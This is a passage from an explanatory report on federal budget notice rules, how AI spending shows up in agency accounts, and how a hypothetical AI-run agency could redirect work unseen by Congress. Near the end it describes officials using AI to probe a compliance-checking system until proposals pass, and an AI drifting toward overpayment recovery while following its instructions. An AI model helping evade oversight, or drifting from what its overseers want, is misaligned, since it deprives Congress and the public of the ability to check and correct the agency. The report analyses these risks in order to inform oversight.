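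The legal question was therefore whether a research account can pay salaries that Congress normally funds from another account. *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Use of Available Department of War Funds* (Trump, 2025), which ordered the payments, limited them to money provided for purposes with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay and cited the purpose statute.

A senior official gave the fuller argument in Roll Call's *Trump's military pay move puts Congress in the back seat on spending*. The official said that military pay is related to research because research needs military personnel to carry it out. The official also said that Congress always meant to keep the military fully funded, and that when the usual account is empty, the money has to come from somewhere else. The official argued that the payments could not violate the Antideficiency Act because the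 research accounts had money, and also that the president needed the funds to carry out the duties of commander in chief.

The administration did consider the defense money in the 2025 reconciliation law off limits for this purpose, because the Constitution forbids appropriations of more than two years for armies and that money was available for five.

Kogan, who worked at OMB under President Biden and is now at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, considers the payments plainly illegal. He argues that if research money can pay any soldier because some soldiers do research, a president can ignore how Congress divided the defense budget among accounts. A later president could use the same reasoning to spend the immigration enforcement budget on disaster relief, since Homeland Security does both. Kogan also points out that most of the White House's historical examples are older than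 the Antideficiency Act. In three of the four later ones, Congress passed a law afterward to approve what the president had done.

The critics have the better argument under GAO's three-step test. A logical relationship satisfies only the first step, and the payments fail the third because Congress provides for military pay separately every year. The administration's reply that the usual account was empty resembles the argument the Comptroller General rejected in the case of the jail in Nome.

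Rich Brady, a former Defense Department budget officer, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the president's public announcement could be interpreted as the legal notification to Congress, although he called the legality of the payments "murky" at best. That interpretation is hard to accept after the Agriculture Department decision, in which GAO rejected a letter sent directly to the right subcommittees because it referred to the wrong year's money. The president's announcement did not identify any account.

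In December 2025 the legal group Democracy Forward asked GAO to look into spending during the shutdown. The group's *Potential violations of the Antideficiency Act* (2025) calls the possible violations serious. A GAO finding could not have recovered the money, and Thomas notes in *Revive Congress's Fiscal Watchdog* that nobody with legal authority was able to block the payments.

The usual political check was also weak because paying the troops was popular. Roll Call found no Democrats who publicly opposed the move itself, though some questioned its legality. A committee that might have punished the department for an unannounced change to a weapons program had little to gain from doing so here.

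The yearly budget tables may not preserve a clear record either. In his memorandum, the president told officials to adjust the accounts after the shutdown, as far as the law allowed, so that the department could continue its earlier spending plans. If they moved the salary costs back to the military pay accounts, the research accounts' totals for the year could look much the same as if there had been no shutdown.

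The administration used the same approach when Homeland Security's funding lapsed in February 2026. It paid airport security officers with money that Congress had provided to "safeguard the borders", according to Thomas, who notes that most U.S. flights are domestic.

### Changes that needed no notice

An agency can also change what its money achieves after spending it. The Defense Department bought components for a missile-defense radar in Hawaii and later began moving the spare ones to a facility that would modify them for a radar in Guam. GAO examined the matter after the Senate Appropriations Committee raised it in a report. GAO found that the department had properly used the Hawaii money for the Hawaii program and had spent none of it on Guam. There was no transfer or reprogramming. The notice rules apply to money, and the department had already committed it by the time the parts moved.

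Similarly, if the Harbor Safety Office bought cameras to inspect cargo ships and later mounted them on ferries, its spending records would still correctly show the purchase of cameras for Inspections.

Agencies can also lend staff to other agencies. Murphy's July letter reports that 16,819 people from outside ICE's deportation branch had supported its operations as of April 4, 2025. More than 400 support staff came from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles applications for visas, residence and citizenship. Murphy considers the loans an unlawful way to add to ICE's budget. But lending staff doesn't have to move money between PPAs, so the lending agency could reasonably conclude that section 503 did not apply. Its budget would show the same number of employees and the same payroll, even though some of them were doing another agency's work. The count was also incomplete,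 because ICE's investigative branch did not track how many of its agents were helping with daily immigration enforcement.

A wrong baseline can also hide a change. GAO's *Department of Energy--Application of the Purpose Statute and Antideficiency Act* (June 2026) found that the Energy Department's budget justification listed "enacted" amounts for fiscal 2025 that differed from what Congress had appropriated. Except in certain defense-related accounts, the 2025 amounts should have matched those for 2024. An agency that measured its reprogrammings from the wrong figures could make a large change without appearing to cross a threshold.

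### Which kind of failure was it?

| Case | What the committees received | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Research Service, 2018 | A letter about the previous year's money | Missing notice |
| Border barrier, 2019–2020 | Public forms with amounts and accounts | Notice given, but approval not sought |
| ICE detention, 2025 | Two notices, after ICE had outspent its budget | Late notice, with too little detail on the programs losing money |
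| Sentinel, 2025 | Notice of a transfer to an unnamed classified project | Uninformative notice, at least for the public |
| Military pay, 2025 | Public statements, then a legal defense after the payday | Missing notice, though the legal duty is disputed |
| Radar parts | No reprogramming to report | No notice required |

Military pay is the hardest case to classify. If Kogan is right, the payments were illegal with or without notice. If the administration is right, the research accounts could lawfully cover the expense, and the law that requires prompt notice of a transfer did not apply because no money moved between accounts. The best reason to think a notice was missing is that the department's own reprogramming system requires it to consult the committees before it makes a large change in the purpose of funds, even within one account. The congressional staff who spoke to Bertuca evidently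 expected such a request.

The administration's theory could weaken the notice rules well beyond this case, because if an agency can decide that an account already covers a new expense, it has nothing to transfer and may have nothing to report. Murphy's July letter describes a similar argument by Homeland Security, which reportedly claimed that money for sheltering released migrants could pay for detention because "shelter" includes detention.

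## How does work done by AI appear in the accounts?

An agency records an employee's work as pay and counts the employee toward its FTEs. When AI does the same job, the cost may appear as contract services, equipment or a payment to another agency, and sometimes no new cost appears. By late 2026, federal agencies had handed many tasks to AI, but people still ran the agencies.

### How much have agencies automated?

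The Defense Logistics Agency, which manages the military's supply chain, had nearly 200 AI agents running autonomously by September 2026, according to its chief information officer (Konkel, 2026, *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps toward a goal without a person directing each one. The number of agents doesn't show how much of the agency's work they do, because one might write a weekly report while another processes thousands of orders. In February, the agency's chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, had warned that "not every problem is an AI problem" (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*).

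In a more ambitious plan, an Army task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to Drew F. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. That does not mean the team is in operation.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that staff cutbacks had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person who checks or approves what the AI does. He wanted AI tools to do the work and then report back. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that Rojas would give agents minimal privileges and have the department continuously monitor them and its networks. This was one official's view, and a Customs and Border Protection official at the same event preferred to keep humans in the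 loop.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) says that AI will not replace its claims processors (Robles, July 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). At a House hearing that month, a VA technology official testified that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Representative Nikki Budzinski, a Democrat, answered that the department had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that this made it harder to keep people involved (FedScoop, *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*).

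The official's assurance covered disability claims, but the department has also automated some decisions about another benefit, paid to survivors of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told the same hearing that the department's inspector general had found legal or procedural problems in almost all of the automated decisions and letters about survivors' claims (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2026). Many of the problems concerned legally required notifications, so they don't show that the department paid the wrong amounts.

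VA reported 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in December 2025. It expects generative AI to help with the "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims. If the AI drafts a decision and an examiner approves it, the examiner has still formally decided the claim, and the budget shows the same salary, whether the review took two hours or two minutes.

VA officials told lawmakers in the spring that greater use of AI had not brought more errors, but Democrats disputed this, according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). In November, employees said that an automated tool for reviewing claims makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, according to Hogan's *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (2026). Budget tables can't settle this dispute, because the department pays less in benefits whether it wrongly denies a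 claim or the veteran never files one.

All of these agencies are partly automated. None of the reports describes an AI-run agency, in which AI makes most of the day-to-day choices about what work to do.

### Where the cost goes

Suppose the Harbor Safety Office uses AI to replace 50 inspectors, whose pay and benefits cost $6 million a year. Where the AI's cost appears in the accounts depends on how the office gets it.

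| How the office gets the AI | Where the cost would probably appear |
|---|---|
| Its own staff build the system | Pay and benefits, as before |
| It hires a firm to process inspection records with AI | Other services from non-federal sources (25.2) |
| It pays a firm to develop a new system | Research and development contracts (25.5) or equipment (31.0) |
| It subscribes to a vendor's AI model | Equipment or one of several service codes |
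| It pays another agency for access to a shared system | Goods and services from federal sources (25.3) |
| A vendor adds AI to software the office already uses | The existing software's code, perhaps at the same price |
| Its parent department buys AI centrally | Possibly another account |

Two real cases illustrate the less obvious rows. *Bot boost* (Skelton, 2026) reports that trained employees at one branch of the Defense Logistics Agency save thousands of work hours by building their own bots for repetitive tasks. Payroll already covers the time they spend building the bots, so a reader looking for a technology purchase might find nothing. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (GAO, 2026, GAO-26-107859) describes a case at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies and manages government buildings. GSA bought software to track building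 maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

No object class is reserved for AI. OMB's *Summary of Changes* (2025), which covers that year's edition of Circular A-11, lists no revisions to Section 83, which defines the object classes. The older rules show why an AI subscription is hard to classify. OMB's *Data on Acquisition, Operation, and Use of Information Technology* (1997) put software in the equipment class, whether bought or leased, but put services that a supplier performed with computers, such as data processing and electronic mail, in the classes for rent, communications and utilities or for other services.

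A subscription to an AI model has features of both, because the agency gets a license to use software and the vendor runs that software on its own computers. Natalie Buda Smith, the Library of Congress's director of digital strategy, told the conference where Rojas spoke that AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment". Agencies often use it that way, but under the 1997 rules two agencies could reasonably have put the same subscription in different classes.

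Contracting for labor has long had a similar effect. In a 2008 handbook, the Department of the Interior told its staff to classify payments for a group of a contractor's employees by the type of contract, not as personnel pay. A reader who sees pay fall and contract services rise can't tell whether software or a contractor's employees took over the work.

The cost can also move to another account. Congress funds VA's computer systems separately from the staff who process benefit claims. If AI does more of their work, spending on pay may fall in one account while spending on technology rises in the other. VA needs legal authority to transfer the savings to the technology account. But if Congress appropriates less for staff and more for technology the following year, there is no transfer to report.

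### One bill for many programs

An agency can usually assign an inspector's salary to the program where the inspector works. The cost of an AI system that many offices share is harder to assign. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, bought a license for facial matching software to use across the department, including at airports. The Air Force developed a chatbot for use across the Defense Department. GSA's USAi platform gives agencies throughout the government access to several companies' models.

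The data behind an AI system can be shared in the same way. The Defense Logistics Agency is moving all its data into a single cloud system, where AI agents could work in the background and flag problems. A bill for that system would cover work on many kinds of supplies.

Suppose the Harbor Safety Office pays $10 million a year for AI agents that serve two programs, Inspections and Research. Inspections has 400 employees and Research has 100. If the office divides the bill by number of employees, Inspections pays $8 million and Research pays $2 million. But Research runs long simulations and uses half of the agents' computing time. If the office divides the bill by computing time, each program pays $5 million.

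Both methods are defensible, and the agents do the same work under either, but the choice changes the reported cost of Research by $3 million, a tenth of its budget. The object-class table shows $10 million in both cases. The program table shows a split, but readers can't interpret it unless they know which method the office used.

If the office pays a flat annual fee, its bill stays the same however much the agents work. With usage pricing, the bill rises when an agency gives the AI more work, but the total doesn't show which program the work was for. The agency would have to keep a more detailed breakdown to show that. GSA is pursuing usage pricing for USAi because it doesn't expect most employees to use it heavily, and it has priced simple and complex requests differently.

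OMB has also removed some instructions that could have helped connect shared technology to the work it supports. In 2025 it dropped a requirement for agencies to include contributions to certain shared services in their budget estimates. It also removed language about the IT Dashboard, a public website on federal technology investments, and about the "solutions" layer of a standard system for classifying technology costs. That layer groups costs by the product or service they support. OMB's general reason for revising the technology section is to follow the requirements in law more closely. Agencies can still keep this information, but OMB gives them fewer instructions to report it.

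### Agencies find AI costs hard to understand

GAO interviewed officials who buy AI at five agencies (GSA and the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs). Officials at all five said that AI costs were difficult to understand, partly because the market was changing quickly and partly because they were unsure how vendors set prices for licenses and services.

GAO also examined 13 AI purchases at four of the agencies (all but Commerce) and analyzed 44 related contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. It chose the purchases to cover a range of uses and contract types, so they can't show how common a problem is across the government, but they are better evidence of how the costs arise.

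In one case, the Army received proposals to charge around $300,000 per vehicle per year to license AI that would help aim a new combat vehicle's weapons. Across the fleet, the licenses would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles. Officials rejected the proposals and looked for cheaper licenses. If they had accepted, a reader who looked only at the purchase of the vehicles would have missed a large annual cost.

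Officials on another Army project said that government buyers often consider only the cost of training an AI model and overlook the computing power and other infrastructure the system will need for as long as the agency uses it. An agency may pay for this infrastructure under a separate cloud contract, so the line that mentions AI can be much smaller than the full cost of the AI work.

These difficulties make budget estimates for AI less reliable than estimates for salaries. An agency knows roughly what 50 inspectors will cost next year because the government sets their pay scales. It may not know what a vendor will charge for a new model, or how heavily its staff will use it. A large gap between the estimate for an AI-heavy program and the later "actual" figure could mean that the agency changed its plans or that it misjudged the cost.

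### Counting contracts that mention AI

Contract descriptions are another place to look for AI in the accounts. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) counted new federal contracts whose descriptions included "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a study for the Brookings Institution. The study was the third in a series, and the three counts covered periods of different lengths, so the table below adds an approximate monthly rate.

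| Contracts that took effect | Number | Per month | Money obligated | Potential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | 7 | $261 million | $355 million |
| January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | 24 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | 58 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

The number of contracts more than tripled between the last two periods, but the monthly rate rose only about 2.4-fold because the last period was longer. The average obligation per contract also rose, from about $1.4 million to $4.1 million.

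The potential value is a poor measure of what agencies were doing because it includes orders they may never place. By March 2026, they had obligated only about 8 percent of it. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department signed agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department can spend up to that amount under each agreement but has not committed to doing so.

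A keyword search also misses a lot of AI. It would not find the maintenance software with the unrequested chatbot unless someone had written "AI" in the contract's description. It would also miss bots that employees build themselves, and contracts that mention only "machine learning" or "automated decision support". VA reported 367 uses of AI in December 2025, but it can't have had more than 71 contracts in the latest count, because it was outside the top three and NASA ranked third with 71. Some of those uses probably shared a contract, and others may have needed no new one.

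The search can also overcount. A contract for a study of AI policy would match, even though no AI did any government work under it. If a large contract includes one small AI tool, the search counts the contract's full value. Because AI has become a selling point, officials and vendors may now use the term for software they would once have described differently, which would raise the count even if agencies were buying the same things.

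The breakdown by agency also doesn't fit the overall total. Denford and colleagues give the Defense Department 657 contracts in the 2024 count, more than the 489 they report for the whole government, and don't explain the difference. The evidence for a steep overall rise is still good, because the number of contracts and the money obligated both grew quickly, but their figures for individual agencies' growth call for more caution.

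Almost all of the spending went to suppliers in two industry groups, one for professional and technical services and the other for information businesses. This fits what officials told GAO, that they often buy AI as a continuing service instead of a finished product. It also suggests that contract services are the best place to start looking for AI in the object-class tables, although most of the money there pays for other things.

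### Checking a claim that AI saved money

A budget justification can explain what the tables do not. For example, the Harbor Safety Office might write that AI let it employ 50 fewer inspectors, which cut its payroll by $6 million, and that it spent $4 million on AI services, for a net saving of $2 million.

A reader could check much of this a year or two later. The FTEs for Inspections should have fallen from 400 to 350, and the account's "actual" figures should show lower pay and higher contract spending. If the FTEs fell but contract services rose by $9 million, the office would need to explain the other $5 million. If the parent department's technology account covered part of the AI bill, the reader would have to add that amount to the office's spending before concluding that the office had saved money.

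These figures would not show that AI did the inspectors' work, because the office might have inspected fewer ships. If it reported 20,000 inspections a year both before and after the change, the average per inspector would have risen from 50 to about 57, which would support its claim. But this evidence would be weak if the office had also begun to count an AI's review of a ship's documents as an inspection.

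AI can save employees time without changing the staffing or salary figures an agency reports. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves employees about two hours a week on average, according to Will. That is 5 percent of a 40-hour week. If the Harbor Safety Office's 400 inspectors saved as much, they would free up the equivalent of 20 full-time jobs, but the office would still report 400 FTEs and pay 400 salaries. Those figures would be the same whether the office used the extra time for more inspections or for something else.

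Rojas described staff cuts as the reason for relying more on AI, not as a result of it. An agency that had already lost employees for other reasons could later describe the lower payroll as a saving from AI. A reader can check this by comparing the years. If the Harbor Safety Office's staff fell in 2025 and it first paid for AI in 2026, AI did not cause the cut.

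## Could an AI-run agency redirect its effort without a notice?

An AI-run agency could redirect much of its work without notifying Congress, as long as the money stayed within one program, project or activity (PPA). No federal agency was AI-run in late 2026, so this example uses an imaginary one, the Benefits Review Agency, which checks whether people receive the right amount of a federal benefit. AI now does most of the checking that employees used to do. Congress funds the agency's operations from a single $1 billion account, pays for the benefits from another, and applies the Homeland Security notice clause.

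### Moving money between programs

The explanatory statement divides the agency's account into four PPAs. Under the clause, the agency must give notice if a PPA gains more than $5 million or 10 percent, whichever is less, or loses 10 percent or more.

| PPA | Budget | Largest gain without notice | Largest cut without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case Review | $400 million | $5 million | Just under $40 million |
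| Payments | $300 million | $5 million | Just under $30 million |
| Appeals | $200 million | $5 million | Just under $20 million |
| Public Service | $100 million | $5 million | Just under $10 million |

Any money that one PPA gains must come from another, so at most three of the four can gain, by up to $5 million each. The agency can therefore move at most $15 million without notice, or 1.5 percent of the account. Case Review could supply all of it and lose less than 4 percent of its budget, but the same cut would take 15 percent of Public Service's budget and require notice.

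This limit holds only if the agency adds up its moves over the year. If each move counted separately, the agency could take $15 million out of Case Review every month, or $180 million in a year. Case Review would shrink from $400 million to $220 million without any notice to the committees.

The clause can be read either way, but Homeland Security's history favors adding the moves up. In 2003 the department twice told the appropriations committees that it intended to reprogram a large amount of the Transportation Security Administration's money. Congress asked GAO to review how this had affected the Federal Air Marshal Service. GAO's *Budget Issues* recommended that the department specify how it would monitor small changes that could together require a notice. In its guidance for fiscal 2005, the department told its components to develop a way to monitor such changes.

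A later case supports the same conclusion. Before the January 2009 inauguration, the Secret Service ran $5.1 million short in its PPA for protecting presidential candidates and covered the gap from another PPA. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2011), Congress had provided $41 million for the work, so the overrun was about 12 percent. Although protecting candidates costs money throughout a campaign, GAO's *U.S. Secret Service* (2010) compared the whole $5.1 million with the limit. The department told the committees on June 30, 2009, at least five months after the Secret Service had committed the money. GAO found that this violated both the notice clause and the Antideficiency Act.

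Adding up the moves only works if the agency keeps track of them. In a related report, GAO found that officials had wrongly decided that the department's guidance on notifying Congress did not apply to the shortfall. The department also had no written guidance on communicating a reprogramming too small to require notice. An AI system could easily keep a running total for each PPA and use it either to warn officials before they crossed a threshold or to stop every increase just short of it, at $4.9 million.

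Congress can remove even this flexibility by making the table part of the law. In the 2026 act, it did so for the main operating accounts of the Homeland Security secretary's office and the department's Management Directorate, which total about $2 billion. The fiscal 2027 bill before Congress repeats the wording for the secretary's office. If the Benefits Review Agency's appropriation had the same wording, the agency would have to divide its money among the four PPAs as the table does. It could still change what it did with the $400 million for Case Review.

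### Changing the work inside a program

Suppose $30 million of the Case Review money pays for a contract for 1 million AI reviews a year, at $30 each. At first, the agency uses all the reviews to find people the government has underpaid. It later uses 60 percent of the reviews to find people the government has overpaid, so that it can recover the money. The contractor still does 1 million reviews for $30 million. No money has moved, so the agency has no transfer to compare with the thresholds.

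Homeland Security's clause also bars an agency from using a reprogramming to create a new function within a PPA. The Benefits Review Agency could argue convincingly that recovering overpayments is not a new function, because a few of its employees already do it. Its case would be weaker if nobody there had ever done it.

The 600,000 redirected reviews cost $18 million, more than the agency could move among all four PPAs without notice. If the explanatory statement had listed the two kinds of review as separate PPAs, the agency would have had to report the change. An agency must report much smaller sums when it moves them between accounts. For example, a footnote in an August 2026 apportionment gives notice that the Secret Service intends to transfer $5,290,095 into its procurement account (OMB, 2026).

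The change could greatly affect the people who receive the benefit. Suppose one review in 20 finds an error, and the average error is $500. Before the change, 50,000 people received a total of $25 million that the government owed them. Afterward, 20,000 people receive $10 million, and another 30,000 get bills for a total of $15 million. As a group, beneficiaries go from gaining $25 million to losing $5 million. The account that pays the benefits would record some of this, but its total also depends on how many people qualify. In a program that pays out billions of dollars, a $30 million change would be easy to miss.

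A fall in the price of AI would give the agency even more freedom, since the budget tables fix the contract's cost but not the number of reviews it buys. When employees do the work, the amount a given sum buys usually changes slowly, because the government sets their pay scales and people can review only so many cases a day. The price of an AI review could halve within a year, which would double the number of reviews the agency could buy for the same sum.

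At $15 a review, the same $30 million would buy 2 million reviews. Congress expected 1 million when it provided the money, and no table assigns the other million to a purpose. The agency could keep all the original underpayment reviews and use the extra million to pursue overpayments. It would then have started a large collection campaign without shrinking any existing service, so people watching for cuts would find none. If the price instead doubled to $60, the agency could do only 500,000 reviews, half the number Congress expected, with no cut in funding.

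The agency could also keep the number of reviews at 1 million and save $15 million. If it spent the savings in other PPAs, it would be moving money, and the $5 million limits would apply. It could spend the savings on more work in the same PPA without telling anyone, so the clause gives an agency a reason to do that.

Homeland Security must separately notify the committees before it awards a contract worth more than $2 million. Under that rule, the Benefits Review Agency would have reported the AI contract when signing it. But neither new instructions to the contractor nor additional reviews at a lower price would normally count as a new award.

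Congress sometimes requires notice when an agency changes an activity, regardless of the cost. Under the 2026 act, Homeland Security must notify the committees at least 10 business days before pausing a training program funded by the Federal Emergency Management Agency's assistance account. The notice must explain the pause and how the agency will make up missed classes. A similar rule for benefit reviews would cover the Benefits Review Agency's change, but the general notice clause does not.

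### Replacing the staff

The agency would have found it much harder to bring in the AI without a notice. Suppose that before the contract, 500 examiners each did 2,000 of the 1 million reviews. They cost $120,000 each, or $60 million in total, and made up a quarter of Case Review's 2,000 employees. The table compares replacing them with the later change in what the AI reviewed.

| Rule | Replacing 500 examiners with AI | Turning 600,000 AI reviews to overpayments |
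|---|---|---|
| Notice of a 10 percent cut in personnel | Applies, because Case Review loses 25 percent | No change in staff |
| Notice of contracting out | Probably applies | The contractor already does the work |
| Notice of savings from staff cuts | Applies if the $30 million saved changes PPA funding levels | No savings |
| Limit on reorganizations | Might apply if the agency closes or merges offices | No change in offices |
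| Notice of a large contract | Applies | No new contract |

Congress can also protect particular jobs. The 2026 act bars Homeland Security from spending its money on a formal competition to contract out the work of several groups of immigration employees, including the officers who handle applications. It also classifies the work of instructors at the department's law enforcement training centers as inherently governmental.

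The limit on reorganizations applies only if the agency uses a particular legal power to rearrange its offices. Homeland Security has told Congress about its use of that power. In a 2008 inquiry, the department gave GAO copies of letters it had sent to congressional committees about earlier reorganizations or transfers. An agency that replaced its examiners without closing their office might not need the power.

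The agency could also avoid the personnel rule by replacing people slowly. If it left vacancies unfilled and Case Review lost 9 percent of its employees each year, the cuts would never reach the 10 percent threshold, because each year's act sets a new baseline. After four years Case Review would have shrunk from 2,000 employees to about 1,370, a fall of 31 percent. The rule on contracting out has no minimum size, so the agency might still have to report the AI contract, but not a system its own employees built.

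Even a proper notice might contain little about how the agency would use the AI. In a 2018 notice, DHS proposed moving $12.5 million from Border Patrol operations to buy 13 sets of small drones for the El Paso area. The form listed the dollars and FTEs affected, the percentage changes and a justification. In a similar notice, the Benefits Review Agency could accurately report that it would lose 500 FTEs and save $30 million. The committees would learn that AI was replacing the examiners, but the agency might not decide to pursue overpayments until a year later.

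The notice rules therefore cover the replacement of staff better than a later change in the AI's work. But the agency would not have had to report the same change when people did the work either. It could have told 300 of its 500 examiners to look for overpayments without sending a notice, because it would have moved no money and cut no staff, though unlike with the AI, 300 people would have known about the change.

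### What AI adds to an old freedom

One view is that the problem comes from how Congress writes appropriations, and that AI changes little. Human-run agencies have always been able to change their priorities within a lump sum, as the Indian Health Service did when it ended direct treatment under the program at issue in *Lincoln v. Vigil*. Agencies can also make many small changes without AI. Riccard and Fiorentino cite a GAO finding that the Army Corps of Engineers reprogrammed money more than 7,000 times in fiscal 2003 and 2004, moving over $2.1 billion among its projects, an average of about $300,000 each time. GAO told the Corps to reprogram less often and manage its project funds better.

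AI could make the existing loophole easier to use, even if it doesn't create a new one. An agency that wants 300 examiners to change their work has to write new instructions, train the examiners and answer their questions, which can take months. With AI, the agency could change the instructions in an afternoon. If the contractor had enough computing capacity, the AI could then complete a year's reviews in a week, before the agency's next monthly report to the committees.

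Human examiners would also carry out the change unevenly. Some offices would start late, and some examiners would interpret the new priority narrowly. An outsider could then compare offices that had changed with those that had not. If a single AI system handled every case, every office would change on the same day, and nobody could make that comparison.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, mathematically models how officials could take advantage of this. In the model, a government builds an AI system that checks whether proposed actions comply with the law. New officials inherit the system and want to use it for purposes its designers would have opposed. They propose an action, see whether the system passes or flags it, and revise the proposal until it passes.

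Suppose each attempt has a probability *q* of passing the review, doing what the officials want and lasting long enough to matter. The chance of at least one success in *M* attempts is then

1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*.

If *q* is 1 percent, officials who make 10 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and officials who make 300 have about a 95 percent chance. An agency's lawyers might have time to draft 10 versions of a proposal, while an AI system could draft 300.

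The model uses no data from real agencies. It also adds little to what officials know about dollar limits, since the $5 million threshold is written in the law. It is more relevant to the vague parts of the notice clause. Officials could have AI rewrite the description of a change until their lawyers agreed that the change was not a "new function", or that a contractor's system was only a tool for employees.

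AI might also write the notices. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that people who draft and sort documents can gain control of decisions that others formally make. For example, after the Hongwu Emperor of Ming dynasty China abolished the post of chief minister in 1380, the emperor had too many documents to handle alone, and secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each one. Emperors could reject a draft but then had to work through the problem themselves, so the secretaries' draft usually became the decision.

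In the Benefits Review Agency, the same AI system might assign the reviews, calculate whether a change crossed a threshold, and draft either the notice or a memo explaining why none was necessary. An official who doubted the memo would have to check the calculations independently. In a human-run agency, the people who change a program and the people who decide whether to report it often work in different offices, so one group can question the other. The Benefits Review Agency would lose that second opinion if one system did both jobs, though the system might well make fewer mistakes than the Secret Service did in 2009.

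### Are employees a check on the agency?

In Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, legal scholars argue that federal employees limit what a president can do. The law protects employees who refuse to break it, and those who obey an illegal order might face prosecution under a later president. Some also have moral or political objections. The scholars expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, the government will design its AI systems to obey.

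They similarly argue that officials might prefer to use AI for their most controversial work, because the government will build its AI systems to keep secrets. Human employees have revealed many scandals through leaks, including the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Leaks have also helped explain budget notices. The Sentinel notice named only a classified project, but what Air Force officials said privately helped connect the money to the president's plane.

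The number of people who know about a change could affect whether anyone reports it. Suppose that each person who knows about the Benefits Review Agency's change has a 1 in 200 chance of telling an inspector general, a reporter or a member of Congress. If 300 examiners know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 78 percent. If only the five people who give the AI its instructions know, the chance is about 2.5 percent. These figures are only a rough guide because real employees influence one another. The chances could also be lower if people see nothing worth reporting, and many would consider recovering overpayments an ordinary part of their job.

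*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that governments have served people reasonably well partly because they need people to run them. Officials use judgment when they apply the law, and police and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. As a partial precedent for governments needing people less, the paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can become less responsive to their citizens. That comparison concerns where a government gets its money, though, so it is only indirect evidence about replacing its employees.

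There are also reasons not to rely on employees. The public elects a president partly to change what agencies do, and an employee who resists a lawful change may be blocking what voters chose. The Lawfare article, whose authors disagree about how large a role AI should have in government, acknowledges that AI could help a president carry out a lawful agenda.

Two benefit scandals that Niu discusses also show that employees are a weak protection if they defer to the system. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme used an automated system to claim debts from welfare recipients and left them to prove that it was wrong. Niu argues that Robodebt made the debts so hard to challenge that the government continued a harmful policy for longer. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to identify possible fraud in childcare benefits, with dual nationality as one sign of risk. Niu argues that the algorithm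 filtered out information that could have shown people were innocent. Neither government had replaced all its employees, and Dutch officials could formally review individual cases, but that did not prevent what a parliamentary inquiry called an unprecedented injustice.

Niu also compared the quality of online public services in ten wealthy democracies from 2016 to 2024, as measured by a United Nations index, with whether a public database recorded any AI failure in each country the following year. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index's scale of 0 to 1, the chance of a recorded failure fell by about 10 percentage points. This result was only marginally significant. A second test also found a negative relationship, but it could use only six of the countries. The database includes only failures that became public, so governments with better online services may have hidden more of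 their failures or had fewer, as Niu acknowledges. Online services are also a poor measure of how much of a government's work AI does. The test is therefore weak evidence that an AI-run agency would hide its mistakes.

### What would replace the employees' knowledge?

Other laws would still limit the agency. If a statute required it to review every account for underpayments once a year, it could not drop 600,000 of those reviews, whatever its appropriation allowed. A duty to pay people the correct amount would limit it less, because that duty does not specify how many errors the agency must look for. After *Lincoln*, a court would probably let the agency decide how to divide its reviews unless another law was more specific.

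People who receive the benefit could also complain. Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight, because Congress waits for someone outside the agency to raise the alarm. In the example, 30,000 people would receive bills, and many would probably contact their members of Congress. Another 30,000 would no longer receive money that the government owed them, but most would never find out, because they would not know that the agency had planned to review their cases. Congress would therefore hear much more about the new collection effort than about the reviews it replaced.

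Members of Congress can ask about both at hearings. They could ask how many reviews of each kind the agency did last year, which would reveal the change immediately if officials answered accurately. Congress can also press for answers. For example, the 2026 act withholds $5 million from the Homeland Security secretary's office until the department answers all the written questions from certain budget hearings. But someone has to know which question to ask. A member who asked only whether the agency had completed its 1 million reviews would be told truthfully that it had, and would not learn about the change.

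AI systems can keep much better records than people do, which is the best reply to the argument about employees. If a human examiner gradually spends more time on overpayments, there may be no record of the change. An AI system can log the date, purpose and outcome of every review, along with the instructions it followed. An auditor could use the log to count the 600,000 redirected reviews exactly and find the day the instructions changed. By contrast, employees who leak usually see only part of what an agency is doing and may misunderstand it.

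But someone outside the agency has to be able to read the log. Examiners can contact Congress on their own initiative, while a log stays with the agency or its contractor until someone asks for it. In Peterson's model, records that help outside overseers reduce the risk of abuse, while more standardized approval rules can help officials learn how to get around them. An agency could keep excellent logs and use them mainly to learn which changes avoid attention.

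### Drift and orders

The Benefits Review Agency's work could also shift toward overpayments without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose officials tell the AI to find as many dollars of error as possible for each dollar it spends, and overpayments turn out to be easier to prove. The AI might move 5 percent of its reviews toward overpayments each month, or 60 percent over a year. Kulveit and colleagues warn about this kind of drift, in which every AI system follows its instructions but the institution as a whole still moves away from what people want.

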